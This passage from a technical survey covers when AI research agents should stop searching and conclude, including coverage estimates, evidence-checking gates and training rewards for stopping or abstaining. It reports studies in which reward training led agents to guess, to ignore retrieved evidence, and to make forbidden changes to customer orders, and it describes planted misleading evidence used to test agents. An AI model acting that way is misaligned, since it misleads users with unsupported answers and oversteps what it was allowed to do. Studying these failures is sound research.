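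Novelty describes only the last search, but an agent can estimate the chance that the next one will find something new by counting how often its findings repeat. Suppose it takes one fact from each of 40 pages, and 8 of those facts turn up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next page brings a new fact is then 8/40, or 20%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) traces the idea to Alan Turing.

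To see why it works, remove any one of the 40 pages and ask whether the other 39 contain its fact. For 8 of the pages they don't, so 8 in 40 pages brought something the rest had not. More formally, let *pᵢ* be the chance that a page contains fact *i*. The expected number of facts seen exactly once in *n* pages, divided by *n*, is

Σᵢ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the chance that the *n*th page brings a new fact. The method needs no assumption about how common each fact is.

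The agent can also estimate how many facts it is missing. The Chao1 estimate, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies to the output of language models, uses the number of facts seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice. If the 40 pages contained 20 different facts, with 8 seen once and 4 seen twice, the estimated total would be 20 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 28. The agent would then be missing about 8 of 28 facts, or 29%, even though the next page has only a 20% chance of containing one of them. Missing facts tend to be rare, so they are harder to find than one would expect from their number.

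Forty pages are too few for much confidence in either figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any mix of facts. At 95% confidence with 40 independent pages, its margin of error is about 83 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 pages. The actual error is usually much smaller than this worst case. However, an agent that stops at the first low estimate runs into the optional stopping problem again. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this with an upper limit that holds at every check, much as e-values do for hypothesis tests.

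The estimate also depends on what counts as the same fact. If the agent records "test changed 1 March" and "new assay from March" as different facts, it will count more facts as seen only once and overestimate how much is left to find.

### Stopping rules in systematic reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which aim to cover all the studies on a question, have a similar problem. A database search may return thousands of records. Software can rank them by likely relevance, but the researchers still have to decide when to stop reading.

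A popular rule is to stop screening after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested it on 21 sets of records that reviewers had already labelled. The target was to find 95% of the relevant records (95% recall), and the rule missed it in 39% of cases. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the rule found at most 53% of the relevant records in the worst 5% of runs.

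The rule fails partly because it ignores how many records remain. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, stopping misses 2 studies when 100 records remain and 100 studies when 5,000 remain.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a statistical test for deciding when to stop screening. Reviewers read a random sample of the remaining records and calculate how likely they would be to find so few relevant ones if recall were still below 95%. They can stop if that probability is below 5%.

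One of their examples shows how much reading this can take. Reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant records, and 5,029 records remained unread. They didn't know the total was 47, so they had to rule out that three or more relevant records remained. If three did remain, a random sample would have to include about 3,200 records to bring the chance of finding none of them below 5%. In a review with more relevant records, reviewers had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369 unread records, which takes a sample of only about 700.

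The random-sampling test missed the target in 3.3% of cases and saved 15% of the reading. A variant that used the records in ranked order missed it in 1% and saved 17%. The rule of 50 saved 41%, but often by missing studies.

Callaghan and colleagues recommend that a stopping rule have a recall target, state how confident the reviewers can be of reaching it, and not depend on settings that nobody can reliably choose in advance, such as the 50 in the rule of 50. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that 57 of 96 reviews that excluded records automatically didn't say how they decided when to stop.

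A research agent could use the same test on a company's files or a long list of search results. But the test needs a fixed collection to sample from, and its result does not apply to documents outside that collection.

### When every search starts from the same wrong idea

The hospital's agent could pass both statistical checks and still miss the cause. Suppose it reads 40 pages, all from searches about outbreaks and ward hygiene, and finds only 12 facts, each at least twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new fact is then zero. The agent next reads a large random sample of the unread results from those searches and finds nothing more about an outbreak, so it also passes the recall test.

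Both results may be correct for searches about outbreaks. Those searches never return the date of the laboratory's test change, so its *pᵢ* is zero and it adds nothing to the Good-Turing sum. The date is also missing from the collection that the recall test samples.

Novelty has the same weakness, and it can also be high when a search finds nothing relevant. One of Soudani and colleagues' questions was about an actress imprisoned for producing a play. Without the controller, the agent spent 89 rounds on generic searches and found none of the seven relevant documents. With the controller, the first intervention suggested that the actress might be Turkish. The next search returned five new documents, a perfect novelty score, but none was relevant. The agent needed a better hypothesis, which the novelty score could not supply. A second intervention suggested Greece under the military junta,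 and the search that followed found five of the seven relevant documents.

Running several different agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The combined results of the seven agents still missed about 20% of the relevant documents on BrowseComp-Plus, and between 35% and 40% on the other two sets.

The hospital's agent can reduce the risk by making a separate estimate for each explanation. Suppose 36 of its 40 pages come from searches about outbreaks and contain no fact seen only once, while the other 4 come from searches about the laboratory and each contain one fact that appears on no other page. The combined estimate is 4/40, or 10%, which makes the research look nearly complete. The estimate for the laboratory searches alone is 4/4, or 100%, so the agent has barely started on that explanation. But the agent can make separate estimates only for explanations it has thought of, which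 would still not include a faulty batch of tests.

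## Does checking the support for a conclusion before release improve it?

An estimate of coverage helps only if a gate stops the agent from concluding when the estimate is poor. Researchers tested three gates in 2026 that act at different moments. EVD-Harness delays a medical diagnosis until a reviewer accepts the evidence for it. Evidence-Carrying Termination checks the figures in a finished answer against a log of where they came from. DeepRewind screens a research agent's intermediate conclusions and withdraws those that later evidence overturns. Agents did better with each gate, but checking the evidence accounts for only part of the improvement.

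### An ideal gate

Every case in MedEVM, the test in which medical evidence arrives one observation at a time, has a marked sufficiency point. Feng and colleagues used these marks to build an ideal gate. For each of nine models, they reran every case the model had answered too early. Whenever the model tried to answer before the sufficiency point, the gate replaced the answer with "wait" and the next observation arrived. The blocked answer did not appear in the later conversation, so the model could not anchor on it. The gate switched off at the sufficiency point, and the model could then answer or keep waiting.

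Accuracy on these cases rose by between 29.6 and 48.4 percentage points. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Cases answered too early (of 1,050) | Accuracy on them without the gate | Accuracy on them with the gate | Gain over all 1,050 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 522 | 32.6% | 76.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 431 | 43.2% | 81.4% | 15.7 points |
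| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% | 7.9 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 178 | 45.5% | 77.0% | 5.3 points |

The last column is a better measure of how much a gate helps, because a gate that only blocks early answers can't improve the other cases. Kimi K2.6 answered early in about a sixth of its cases, so even perfect timing added only 5.3 points overall.

The gate also lost some right answers, as doctors' checklists can. Across the nine models, it corrected 49% to 73% of the wrong early answers and lost 6% to 24% of the right ones, because the model either switched to a wrong answer or never answered. The gate still produced a net gain in right answers, since most of the early answers were wrong. But if 85% of Kimi K2.6's early answers had been right, the same rates of correction and loss would have produced no net gain.

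Models often stopped just short of the information they needed. Feng and colleagues separately analyzed answers given one observation too early. After seeing the missing observation, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first 20 to 33 percentage points more often than in their original answers.

Nobody could use this gate in practice, because it relies on marks that other models made after seeing the whole case. The model also always received enough evidence without having to look for it. The equivalent for the hospital's agent would be a supervisor who already knew that the laboratory's records would settle the question, arranged for the agent to receive them, and held the report until the agent had read them.

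### A gate that has to judge for itself

EVD-Harness, the practical system that Feng and colleagues built next, has no access to the sufficiency point. It does have a reference work, which they compiled from published case reports after excluding the sources of MedEVM and other medical tests. An entry lists diseases that are easy to confuse, the features they share and the finding that separates them. After each new observation, the system goes through these steps:

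1. It adds the observation to the patient's record and retrieves the reference entries that bear on the candidate diagnoses.
2. The model reads the record and the entries, then proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. If the model proposes a diagnosis, a reviewer examines it. The reviewer is another call to a language model, in a separate context. It has to explain which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, name any missing information that could change the choice, and quote the findings it relies on.
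4. The system checks that each quotation matches the patient's record word for word. The reviewer gets one chance to correct faulty quotations.
5. The system releases the diagnosis if the reviewer accepts it and sees no important gap, and if the quotations are genuine. Otherwise it waits for the next observation.

The table shows the results without and with EVD-Harness, counting unanswered cases as wrong.

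| Model | Accuracy | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

With EVD-Harness, accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points. Shuffling the early evidence changed the outcome in 1–5% of cases, down from 29–45%. The models gave the wrong diagnosis suggested by strong misleading findings in 6–16% of cases, down from 27–66%.

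However, the largest gain came mainly from Claude Opus 4.8 no longer leaving most of its cases unanswered. It still answered too early about as often as before. A reviewer that can only accept a diagnosis or hold it back can't have caused the increase in answers on its own.

### Which part of EVD-Harness helped?

Feng and colleagues tested 200 of the cases with the reviewer, the reference or both removed. Removing the reviewer also removed the quotation check, so the results don't show what the check adds on its own. This table shows accuracy.

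| Model | Neither | Reviewer only | Reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 86.5% |

The reviewer alone added between 2.5 and 11 points. The reference alone added between 2.5 and 22, and for every model except Claude Opus 4.8 it added at least twice as much as the reviewer.

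Without the reference, the reviewer also let most early answers through. Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 52.5% of cases with neither the reviewer nor the reference, in 47.0% with only the reviewer, and in 19.5% with only the reference. A reviewer that doesn't know which finding separates two diseases probably won't notice that the finding is missing. In the trials with doctors, too, lists of possible diagnoses helped more than general questions about bias.

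Accuracy also depends on how the reference presents information. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the pages retrieved by an ordinary text search to show how each pair of candidates differs, accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points.

About three quarters of Claude Opus 4.8's total gain on these cases came from changes that did not involve checking the evidence. EVD-Harness shows the model only its two most recent actions, so that a long run of "wait" does not encourage more waiting. This change alone raised accuracy from 37.5% to 46.5%. Switching to EVD-Harness's answer format and its way of processing responses raised it to 75.0%, with no reference and no reviewer. The same switch lowered the other four models' accuracy by between 5.5 and 11.5 points, so a developer who copied the format alone could easily make an agent worse.

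The reviewer lowered accuracy when there was no further evidence to wait for. Feng and colleagues also ran EVD-Harness on DiagnosisArena, whose questions supply all the evidence at once. Removing the reviewer raised accuracy for all five models, by 2 to 8 points. Answers the reviewer rejected counted as wrong, and the delay gave the model no new evidence.

They used the same questions to test whether extra computation could explain the gains. Taking the most common of six independent answers did better than the full EVD-Harness for two of the five models and about 2.5 points worse for the other three. MedEVM had no such comparison, so some of its gains may have come from making more calls to the model.

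### Checking an answer against receipts

A program can replace the reviewer when the answer consists of facts and figures. Liu (2026) tested such a system, Evidence-Carrying Termination, in *When May an Agent Stop?* The table illustrates its four parts with invented infection counts.

| Part | What it contains | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The values the answer must include, the place and dates each must cover, and the calculations allowed. The agent does not write it. | Give recorded infections in March divided by those in February, for the whole hospital. |
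| Ledger | A receipt for every use of a tool, with the result, what it covered and whether the tool worked. | Receipt 1: 24 infections, February, whole hospital. Receipt 2: 48 infections, March, whole hospital. |
| Certificate | The agent's values, with the receipts and the calculation behind each one. | 2.0, from receipts 1 and 2, by division. |
| Replay | The program repeats the calculation from the receipts. | 48 / 24 = 2.0 |

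The agent may finish only if every check succeeds. If receipt 1 covered just the surgical wards, the program would reject the certificate and return a code for the mismatch, and the agent would have to keep working. The certificate also contains a digital fingerprint of the ledger, so the agent can't use it with the log of a different run.

Liu first tested the system on 288 records with deliberate faults, such as a missing value, the wrong dates or a receipt that did not exist. The system approved none of them, while the stopping rule of an existing agent program approved 252. This result is weak evidence because Liu designed the faults to match the checks, and the existing rule approved the records through built-in shortcuts without calling a language model.

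The faults did help show which checks were necessary. Without the check for missing values, the system approved all 36 records that lacked a value. Without the replay, it approved all 36 records with a value altered after the agent retrieved it. Removing the check for invented receipts made no difference, because other checks caught the same records.

A second experiment let agents continue working after a rejection. Each of 22 tasks started three times with complete evidence and three times with a gap the agent could fill, for 66 runs of each kind. Agents had up to four decisions and three more tool calls.

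| Checker | Ended too early (of 66 with a gap) | Wrongly held back (of 66 complete) | Finished with full support (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language-model critic | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The five extra supported answers could be due to chance. The clear benefit is that unsupported answers disappeared. Since neither the controller nor the new system held back any complete run, the new system must have completed about 31 of the 66 runs that had a gap, compared with 26 for the controller. The remaining 35 or so ended without an approved answer. The new system therefore replaced most of the controller's unsupported answers with no answer rather than a supported one, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

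The language-model critic made both kinds of mistake even though it could read the full record of each run. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model, so a current one might do better. But Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found similar problems when a newer model judged records of customer-service agents that could change bookings and orders. In 11 of these records, human reviewers had confirmed that the agent made a change it should not have. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11. With the company's policy document in its instructions, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of 55 fully correct records.

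A simple program that checked only whether the agent had made a change when the task required one, and had made none when it didn't, also caught all 11 and failed just 2 of the 55. It had the advantage of using the benchmark's answer key to determine whether each task required a change. It still missed more than half of the 53 records in which the agent had made a wrong decision about a change, mostly because the agent was right to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

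Evidence-Carrying Termination has a similar limitation. It guarantees that the figures follow from the recorded evidence, provided that the ledger is accurate and the contract lists everything that matters. Liu's tasks were synthetic questions with a definite form, such as adding up figures or finding the largest few. A program can't check a causal claim such as "the new test caused the rise" by replaying a calculation. The hospital's contract could require the agent to look up the date of the test change, but only if whoever wrote the contract had thought of the laboratory. If the contract required only the ratio, the agent could fully support that figure and still wrongly attribute the rise to an outbreak.

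### Commitments that the agent can take back

DeepRewind is the mid-run gate that Abaskohi and colleagues built for research agents. It keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, hypotheses, plans and drafts, and of which ones depend on which. Before the agent accepts a claim, the system calculates a risk from four numbers between 0 and 1:

risk = (*N* + *L* + *R*)/3 × (1 − *D*)

*N* is how much the commitment would reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. *L* is the share of the evidence, weighted by reliability, that contradicts the claim. *R* reflects how much later work the agent would have to withdraw or redo if the claim proved wrong. *D* is the estimated chance that later research would expose such a mistake. The system blocks the claim if the risk is above 0.35, or if the evidence for and against it is substantial and nearly balanced.

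Suppose the hospital's agent has read only the news story and is about to accept the claim that there is an outbreak. Accepting it would change the probabilities of the three explanations from 50%, 30% and 20% to 90%, 5% and 5%, which gives an *N* of 0.58. The agent has found no evidence against an outbreak, so *L* is 0. Four items in its plan and draft would depend on the claim, which makes *R* 0.6. The average of the three values is 0.39. If all the remaining searches are about outbreaks, *D* is close to 0, so the risk is about 0.39 and the system blocks the claim. If the agent also plans to contact the laboratory and *D* is 0.5, the risk falls to 0.20 and the system allows the claim.

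So the formula does not directly measure how well the evidence supports a claim. An agent using it can accept a poorly supported claim if the agent could easily undo it and is likely to discover a mistake. That is reasonable for a working hypothesis but would be a bad rule for releasing a final report. The formula also handles one-sided searches poorly. If an agent has never looked for contrary evidence, *L* is 0, which lowers the calculated risk, so the estimate of *D* has to compensate.

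The second half of the system deals with claims that turn out to be wrong. It withdraws a claim when strong, reliable evidence against it arrives and the claim's estimated probability falls below 50%. It then marks the plans and drafts that relied on the claim as out of date, but keeps findings that have independent support. If the laboratory's records contradicted the claim that there was an outbreak, the system would mark the agent's paragraph on ward hygiene as out of date and keep the infection count for March.

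*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) traces this idea to the truth maintenance systems of 1979, which recorded the justification for each belief and tracked what happened to the belief as assumptions changed. The paper also recalls a distinction between revising a belief and giving it up, since giving up a belief does not mean believing the opposite. An agent that withdraws "outbreak" should go back to considering all three explanations, unless it has evidence that there was no outbreak.

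According to *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026), a withdrawal is safe only if every remaining belief is independent of the faulty claim or has been derived again without it. DeepRewind does not always meet this condition, because an outdated item could survive when the graph lacked a link between it and the claim it depended on.

### Did DeepRewind make research better?

Abaskohi and colleagues added the system to Open Deep Research, a publicly available research agent, and tested it with four models on two sets of 100 research tasks. On average, recall (the share of expected findings that appeared in the report) rose by 3.6 percentage points, and precision (the share of reported findings that matched expected ones) rose by 3.1 points. These are modest gains from a low base. On DRBench, for example, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 36.5% to 40.3%, so its reports still missed most of the expected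 findings.

The system made more difference when the agent started with misleading information. The researchers planted evidence before a GPT-4o agent began its research, then measured how often the agent avoided adopting the planted claim without independent support.

| Planted evidence | Avoided the claim without DeepRewind | Avoided it with DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the proposition under study | 43.8% | 72.4% |
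| Contradicted the proposition | 38.2% | 76.0% |
| Was a distraction | 61.2% | 83.4% |

The planted contradictions lowered the ordinary agent's recall on DRBench from 16.2% to 13.5%. With DeepRewind, recall fell only from 19.6% to 18.2%.

Another result needs more caution. Abaskohi and colleagues report that DeepRewind reduced premature commitments, meaning those that later evidence in the same run overturned, by 59%. Averaged over three experiments in which the GPT-4o agent started from different beliefs, the share of accepted commitments that were later overturned fell from 34.0% to 13.9%, which matches the reported reduction. In the hardest experiment, where the agent started from the least plausible of five beliefs, the share fell from 46.4% to 20.2%.

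An agent that commits less will have fewer commitments overturned, even if its judgement is no better. Measuring the share of commitments overturned, rather than the count, removes part of this problem, since rejecting claims at random would not change the share. But an agent can still lower the share by committing later in the run, when less evidence remains that could overturn anything. Abaskohi and colleagues give the share but not the number of commitments the agents accepted, so it's hard to tell how much of the reduction came from better judgement. The rise in recall is more convincing evidence of better judgement, because an agent that had only become less willing to commit would probably have reported fewer findings.

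Blocking claims helped more than withdrawing them. With GPT-4o on DRBench, recall was 16.2% with neither, 17.8% with withdrawal only, 19.0% with blocking only and 19.6% with both. Calculating the risk without acting on it made almost no difference.

The gains also don't prove that the risk estimates are accurate. Abaskohi and colleagues could not check the estimates because neither set of tasks records what would have followed from each commitment. They tried only a few settings and reported the best, so the results may slightly overstate how well the system would do on new tasks.

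### What do the checks cost?

Checking itself added little time or expense where researchers measured it. DeepRewind took 14% more time and used 6.5% more input text than the ordinary agent. The input text includes DeepRewind's own calls to a model, so it can hardly have searched much more than the ordinary agent did. Evidence-Carrying Termination needed about one more decision per run than the existing controller, which added 2.3 seconds and cost a quarter of a US cent. EVD-Harness needs at least one extra call for every diagnosis the model proposes, and somebody has to compile the reference first.

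A gate can save computation if it stops an agent from building on a mistake. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a gate for coding agents in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*. The gate blocks changes to software until the agent has looked at the relevant code, such as other parts of the program that use the function it wants to change. With the gate, the share of 500 tasks that agents solved rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, and the agents processed 1.4% to 12.1% less text.

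Xu and colleagues also let the model review and revise its finished work up to three times, which took about as much extra computation as the gate. This lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 1.8 points, so computation alone does not explain the gate's benefit. The gate can verify that an agent looked at the code but not that it understood it, and the medical students who settled on a misleading diagnosis had also looked at everything.

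More checking is not always better. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), another experiment with coding agents, checking every step cost more and solved fewer tasks than checking selected steps. One version solved 73% of the tasks while checking only about 5% of the steps.

The greater harm can come from blocking good work. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a trial in which a checker recorded its verdicts without enforcing them. The checker would have blocked 518 pieces of work, only 2 of them correctly. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends reporting how often a gate accepts defective work together with how often it rejects sound work, because a gate that rejects everything never accepts defective work.

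Im also tested gates on the customer-service agents and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In the group with the strongest trend, shop orders handled by GPT-4.1, the full set of gates turned 17 successful runs into failures and 4 failures into successes, although this could be chance. In one of these runs, the checker rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was in the record, at character 950 of a message, but the checker received only the first 800 characters. The contractors who reviewed the CIA's claims about aluminium tubes were similarly limited to what the CIA gave them.

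These experiments make a good case for gates that send the agent to get something specific. EVD-Harness, Evidence-Carrying Termination and the gate for coding agents all did this, so their agents could use the delay to find what was missing. The case for asking a second model whether a conclusion is well supported is much weaker. If the hospital's agent had read six pages about outbreaks, a reviewer with the same six pages might well approve its report. A reviewer with a reference entry on how new laboratory tests can mimic outbreaks would have a reason to hold the report until the agent found out when the test changed.

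## Can agents be trained to stop at the right time instead?

A gate catches a premature conclusion after the agent has reached it. Developers could instead train the agent to keep searching until it has enough evidence and then stop, so that it needs no reviewer while it runs. So far, training has made agents search more efficiently and answer more accurately, but it has been much less successful at teaching them to recognise when there is no answer to find.

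Telling an agent when to stop takes less work than training it, but the agent may still stop for the wrong reason. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), allowing Qwen3-8B to answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but when it stopped did not depend on what it had found.

### Why rewarding right answers is not enough

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each question several times, a program compares its final answers with the correct one, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

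Suppose the hospital's agent makes three attempts. It guesses "new test" after reading one news story, then gives the same answer after checking the laboratory's records, and finally abstains because it can't find the records. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The lucky guess earns as much as the supported answer, and the abstention earns no more than a wrong answer would. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of reward also gives full credit to an agent that searches, ignores the results and answers from memory.

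Such a reward also encourages the agent to guess rather than abstain. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured this by asking Qwen2.5-7B questions whose supporting pages they had deleted. The model abstained on 47% of them before training, but on only 3–14% after 100 steps of training that rewarded only right answers.

However, the same kind of training can also make an agent search more. *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on single-fact questions from 17% to 38%, while average searches rose from 1.1 to 2.0. This fits the first version of SeekBench, where trained agents answered without good evidence less often than an untrained one. But the rate of unnecessary searches also rose, from 13% to 33%, which suggests the agent had learned that searching helps but not when to stop.

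### Pairs of nearly identical histories

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained the stopping decision directly. Their medical version works like this:

1. Language models play a doctor who asks questions and a patient who answers them.
2. After each answer, another model, Llama-3.1-8B, diagnoses the patient 50 times from the conversation so far. The share of correct diagnoses is the success rate.
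3. The researchers look for a single answer that raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to that answer becomes an example of when to stop.
4. GPT-4o replaces the last question with a different one, and tries again until the success rate is below 30%. The altered conversation becomes an example of when to continue.
5. GPT-4o writes a reason for each decision.
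6. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learns to imitate the reasons and decisions.

In an example on the *CaRT* project page, a patient has chest pain, trouble breathing, nausea and tingling. When the doctor asks about stress, the patient describes episodes of a racing heart and terror of dying, which is enough to diagnose a panic attack. In the altered version, the doctor instead asks about respiratory disease in the family and the patient says there is none, so the right decision is to keep asking questions.

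The two conversations are equally long, so the model can't learn to tell them apart by counting questions. A model that Liu, Qu and colleagues trained on ordinary examples seemed to rely on that count, becoming more likely to stop as a conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. With training on the pairs, the chance of stopping jumped when the decisive answer arrived.

CaRT was tested on 261 conversations about new cases and, to measure transfer, 233 about skin diseases. Each model was compared with a rule that stopped it after a fixed number of questions, equal to its average. CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than the fixed rule on both sets, though its advantage was smaller on skin diseases. On that set, the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than the fixed rule.

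The value of the written reasons is less clear. They consistently helped in the main stopping test, but in another test, training without them worked better. Models had to decide whether to stop or continue in 102 conversations, made up of originals and their altered versions. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, compared with 85% for the model trained on the pairs without reasons and 66% for the one trained with reasons. Liu, Qu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without reasons had fitted its training examples too closely. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states did better on the model trained with reasons (77% against 65%), but this comparison used only about 30 conversations.

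In the mathematical version of CaRT, a model is trained to stop reasoning at the right time. The training used 2,000 problems, and the "continue" example in each pair came from an earlier point in the same solution. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, CaRT solved more problems with less writing than the untrained model or one trained on ordinary examples. Adding reinforcement learning made the reasoning slightly longer but no more accurate.

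CaRT's standard for sufficient evidence is looser than MedEVM's sufficiency point. CaRT counts evidence as sufficient when Llama-3.1-8B usually gets the diagnosis right, which can happen while other diagnoses still fit. CaRT also leaves the choice of questions to a separate model, so even if it correctly kept the hospital's agent from stopping, it wouldn't direct the agent to ask the laboratory.

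### Learning from redundant and premature stops

Zhang, Dong and colleagues train search agents on their own mistakes. They take a finished run, return to each point where the agent searched, and tell it to answer with what it already has. If that answer is right, they count the search as redundant. If the agent's original answer was wrong, they assume it stopped too early and tell it to search again.

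Each mistake produces a pair of runs, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred run is the shorter one when the mistake was a redundant search, and the one with an extra search when the mistake was stopping too early. Training makes the preferred run more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers used 20,000 examples from Natural Questions, where most questions need only one fact, and HotpotQA, where questions require combining documents. They started with agents that had already been trained with reinforcement learning to search.

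| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% → 39.4% | 2.01 → 1.90 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% → 41.4% | 2.64 → 2.57 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% → 47.8% | 3.20 → 3.11 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 44.0% → 45.4% | 1.02 → 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.1% → 42.8% | 1.46 → 1.41 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 56.9% → 58.0% | 2.17 → 2.10 |

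These gains are small, about one percentage point of accuracy and 3–6% fewer searches, though the paper calls them substantial. They carried over to 2WikiMultiHopQA, which supplied no training examples, but its questions resemble HotpotQA's.

Most of the benefit came from training on the redundant searches. The 7B model reached 39.2% on Natural Questions when it trained only on redundant searches, and 38.7% when it trained only on premature stops. After training only on premature stops, it searched more, but the extra searches rarely produced a right answer.

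The labels are also crude, because a wrong answer may come from misreading a page rather than from stopping early, and a right answer may be a guess. Suppose the hospital's agent, forced to answer before it contacts the laboratory, says "new test" because that is a common cause. The answer is right, so the method labels the call to the laboratory as redundant and trains the agent to skip it. *AutoSearch* (2026) has the same problem, because its reward peaks at the earliest step where the agent can give the correct answer. An agent trained this way could stop making the checks that would show whether its guess is right.

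### Paying for evidence as well as answers

Other methods from 2026 reward agents for finding evidence. For *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 14,000 questions with known parts and supporting passages. One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to, so the agent has to identify the king, his father and the dynasty. The agent earns credit for a search when it finds the passages for a part the agent hadn't yet covered.

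Training agents with an evidence reward, credited to the search that earned it, raised their average score on seven sets of questions from 51.3 to 54.3, where 100 means every answer matches the correct one word for word. When the credit went to the whole run instead, the score was only 52.6. Agents trained with and without the reward answered about equally well once they had the same evidence, so the gain seems to come from finding more evidence.

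Rewards for finding evidence can take other forms. *SIGHT* (2026) gives the agent partial credit if the evidence it extracted contains the right answer, even when its final answer is wrong. *OASES* (2026) rewards each search according to how much it improves the answer an evaluator can give at that point, and penalises a search that makes the answer worse.

An agent can find evidence and still not use it, so Cheng and colleagues also reward the agent for relying on evidence. They delete the retrieved passages from a sample of runs and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every training attempt would take too much computation, so they train a small program to predict the result from the model's internal state. The reward is higher when the answer relies on the evidence and the model couldn't have answered from memory. Repeated searches reduce the reward.

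With this reward, a 7B model got 51% of Natural Questions right using 1.9 searches per question. The same model trained mainly on right answers got 42% with 3.1 searches. When the researchers replaced the decisive fact in the evidence, the first model kept its old answer in 2.8% of cases and the second in 4.6%. This test is similar to rerunning the hospital's agent with altered laboratory records, except that it now shapes the agent during training.

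The advantage over simpler methods may be small, though. People who checked answers to 600 questions found that 36.0% were both right and supported, compared with 35.5% for a model trained with GPT-5 as the judge of its evidence.

### When there is no answer to find

Yang and colleagues penalized wrong answers to make abstaining worthwhile. When the agent had found the main evidence, its reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of λ, Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so the agent should answer only if its probability of being right is higher than that. A developer who wants the agent to answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right would set λ to 19. Yang and colleagues set it to 0.1, which gives a threshold of only about 9%. They also included questions with the evidence deleted, where the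 reward for abstaining was 1.

A common training method can cancel the effect of this penalty's size because it rescales the rewards within each group of attempts at a question. If some attempts in a group abstained and the rest were wrong, the rescaled rewards are the same whether λ is 0.1 or 19. Yang and colleagues therefore left out the rescaling.

Their agent abstained on 38% of questions with deleted evidence, compared with 1% for an agent trained on right answers alone. But it also abstained on 28% of questions whose evidence was still available. The training made it abstain much more often, but only slightly improved its ability to distinguish between the two kinds of question.

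A fixed reward for abstaining can do worse. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent that received a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and 1 for a right answer ended training abstaining on 99.9% of questions. It had started training without any examples of how to search, so abstaining was the easiest way to get any reward.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead give a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong, and reduce the reward if it abstains too often. In an agent that had first learned to search from examples, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered from 56% to 66%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55% to 53%.

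That is a good trade if wrong answers are harmful. But knowing which questions are usually hard is different from noticing that evidence is missing. When Yang and colleagues tested the released agent on questions whose evidence had been deleted, it never abstained. The contrast is so large that a difference in instructions or setup may explain part of it.

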